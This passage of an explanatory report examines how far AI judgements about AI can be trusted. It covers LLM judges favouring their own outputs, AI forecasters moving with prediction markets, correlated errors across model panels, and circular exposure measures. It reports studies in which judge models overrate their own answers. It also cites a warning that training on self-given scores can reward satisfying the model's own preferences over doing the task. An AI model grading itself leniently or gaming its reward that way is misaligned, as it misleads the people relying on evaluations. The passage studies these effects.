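The ratio is 1.5 for a judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, and 1 for a judge that is equally lenient to all models. The table gives the ratios for six of the twelve judges on programming problems, where the correct marks came from running the code, and on medical conversations, where they came from a vote among five models.

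| Judge | Accuracy as a judge of code | Self-preference ratio, code | Self-preference ratio, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code. A judge that wrongly passes only 1% of other models' failures reaches a ratio of 20 by passing 20% of its own. Much of the gap may also come from repeated misreadings rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it again when it marks the code, which affects the score in the same way.

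On the medical benchmark, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. A gap of that size could determine which of two leading models ranks first. Pombal and colleagues also warn that if a developer uses the scores a model gives itself to train it further, the model may get better at satisfying its own preferences without getting better at the task.

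Other research suggests that many earlier studies exaggerated how much models favor their own answers when acting as judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge often picks its own wrong answer over a correct one because the question is too hard for it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge still picked the wrong one. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

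On a set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning. After the correction, only 6.8 percentage points of this were due to self-preference. In repeats of the four earlier studies, uncertainty about hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and 51% of the findings remained statistically significant.

Whether the judge was biased or confused affects the choice of remedy, though it makes little difference to someone who only wants to know if a score is too high. A judge from another company may fix a bias, but if the question is too hard for every judge, the tester needs a human expert or a program that checks the answer.

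In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were also modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, though this did not substantially change how the models compared. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, perhaps because the test mixed subjects where it favours itself with subjects where it doesn't.

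Having a second model from the same family check a model's judgement helps only a little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), researchers added misleading cues to questions, such as false appeals to authority. When a second Qwen model checked the first one's judgement, accuracy on the authority questions rose from 66.5% to 74%. A checker from a different family did better on three of the four types of cue. Even a checker from a different developer may be too similar to the model it checks, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves.

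### AI forecasters on AI progress

An AI forecaster is usually a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Such a system can forecast when AI will be able to do a particular task as easily as it can forecast an election. If the system is built on Claude, its forecast about AI is partly a forecast about Claude's successors.

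Until recently, few people had a reason to rely on those answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points.

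On a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave the correct outcome a 60% chance, a gap of 20.03 points means the bots gave it about 49%, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave it about 59.8%.

Four of the ten professionals beat every single bot, so the best individual people are still ahead. The questions covered many subjects, so the result doesn't specifically measure skill at forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from a different benchmark in July 2026. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record.) In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a 2025 claim that language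 models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though de Neufville now works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it describes the mechanism this route requires. An AI forecaster that relies on prediction markets will change its forecast when the market moves, even if nothing has happened to justify the change. Its example is a Federal Reserve decision on which Good Judgment's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

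Suppose a market price implies a 40% chance that AI will pass some milestone by the end of 2027. An AI forecaster reads a few enthusiastic articles, starts from the market price and publishes 44%. Traders who respect its record buy until the price reaches 43%. A second AI forecaster starts from 43% and publishes 46%. The forecast has risen by six points without any new information about AI.

The conditions for this example exist. For instance, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the probabilities and reasoning of three AI forecasters alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, where other forecasters can read them. But there seems to be no study of whether published AI forecasts change people's forecasts of AI progress, or whether later AI forecasters then copy the change. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots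 during its tournaments, which prevents the bots from copying them there but not in ordinary use.

### How many opinions five models are worth

A common defence against all these problems is to ask several models. That helps less than it seems if the models make the same mistakes. If every estimate has the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have correlation r, the error variance of the average of n estimates is:

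σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n estimates are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models, since 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

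| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 9 models | 274 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 274.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The r in the formula is the correlation between the models' errors, not between their answers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's three raters gave task scores that correlated at 0.868 to 0.898. If their errors were as closely correlated, the three would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent raters. But models also agree when they are right, so the effective number of raters could be much higher. To find it, a researcher would have to test AI on some of the tasks, subtract the results from each model's ratings and correlate the differences.

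A panel of models from five families reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but did not remove it. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, much worse than the top ten bots. The larger team did worse mainly because it included many weaker bots, so choosing good forecasters mattered more than having many. Correlated errors can't explain on their own why it did worse, because they only limit how much extra bots help.

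### How far a "yes" should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, and the model answers that it can. How much this should change the reader's estimate depends on how often the model answers yes for tasks it can't do. For example, a model might answer yes for 95% of the tasks it can do and 85% of those it can't. If it were asked about 100 tasks of each kind, it would answer yes 180 times, and 95 of those answers would be correct, so a yes should raise the reader's estimate only from 50% to about 53%.

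| | Can do the task | Can't do the task | Share it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 95 | 85 | 95 ÷ 180 = 53% |
| Says no | 5 | 15 | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

If the model says it can do a task, a reader who thought the chance was 50% should raise it to about 53%. The model says yes to nearly all the tasks it can do, but it would probably also say yes to a task it can't do, so the answer carries little information. Its answers have an AUROC of 0.55 for separating the two kinds of task, where 0.5 is chance. Barkan and colleagues found that newer models aren't necessarily better at this.

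A no is more informative here and should lower the belief to 25%. This assumes the model rarely answers no. If training on old articles had led it to understate its abilities, so that it answered yes for just 70% of the tasks it could do and 60% of those it couldn't, a no would lower the belief only to about 43%.

Several yeses add up only if the models are independent. Each yes in the first example multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. Five independent models that all said yes would raise a 50% belief to about 64%. If the five are worth only 1.2 models, the belief stays at about 53%. (This is a rough guide, because the formula for shared error applies to averages instead of yes-or-no answers.)

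### When the charge of circularity fails

Whether an estimate is circular is separate from whether it is accurate. The two chatbots that answered the newspapers may have been correct about bookkeeping. The second answer is still circular, because it could have been the same even if both chatbots had been wrong.

The difference is clearest in a simplified version of Anthropic's usage measure, which gives a task a score above zero only if GPT-4 had rated it at least 0.5 in 2023. Imagine 100 tasks, of which GPT-4 rates 50 as exposed and 50 as unexposed. People use AI for 30 of the exposed tasks and 20 of the unexposed ones.

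| | Rated exposed | Rated unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people use AI for | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Tasks with a score above zero | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The first row shows that the ratings are somewhat informative. In the second row, they look excellent at ruling tasks out, but only because the measure used the ratings themselves to exclude every case that would have counted against them. Recording ten times as many conversations would not help, since the same filter would exclude any new counterexamples.

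Suppose a researcher keeps every use but collects data only from programmers. The results may be badly wrong about nurses, but they are not circular. Records from nurses could correct them, because the original ratings do not determine what those records contain.

In a passage that Lund and colleagues quote, Yin and colleagues write that exposure research rests on a foundation that is "itself a function of the technology it seeks to evaluate". This complaint treats unreliability and circularity as one problem. Their evidence is that different models give very different scores, which shows that the scores are unreliable. It would show circularity only if a model's earlier ratings, or its own performance as the rater, also determined the results that people use to check the ratings.

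The charge fails when someone checks a model's statement against an outcome the model did not produce, because it then doesn't matter where the statement came from. A bot in the Metaculus tournament may have copied its forecast from a market or a newspaper, but its score is still fair because it depends on whether the event happens. The same is true when a computer runs a model's code, or when Anthropic compares Claude's time estimates with the times developers recorded.

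Some checks are only partly independent. Pombal and colleagues' medical marks came from a vote among five models, and the panel included a member of each judge's model family. A bias that a judge shared with the panel would therefore have counted as correct marking. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes self-preference look smaller than it is. Forecasts can also affect their own outcomes. If a prediction that AI will soon handle tax returns persuades investors to fund the work, it may come true partly because someone published it.

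A check also covers only the kind of statement it tested, so the developers' times for software tasks can't confirm Claude's estimates for lawyers' or teachers' tasks.
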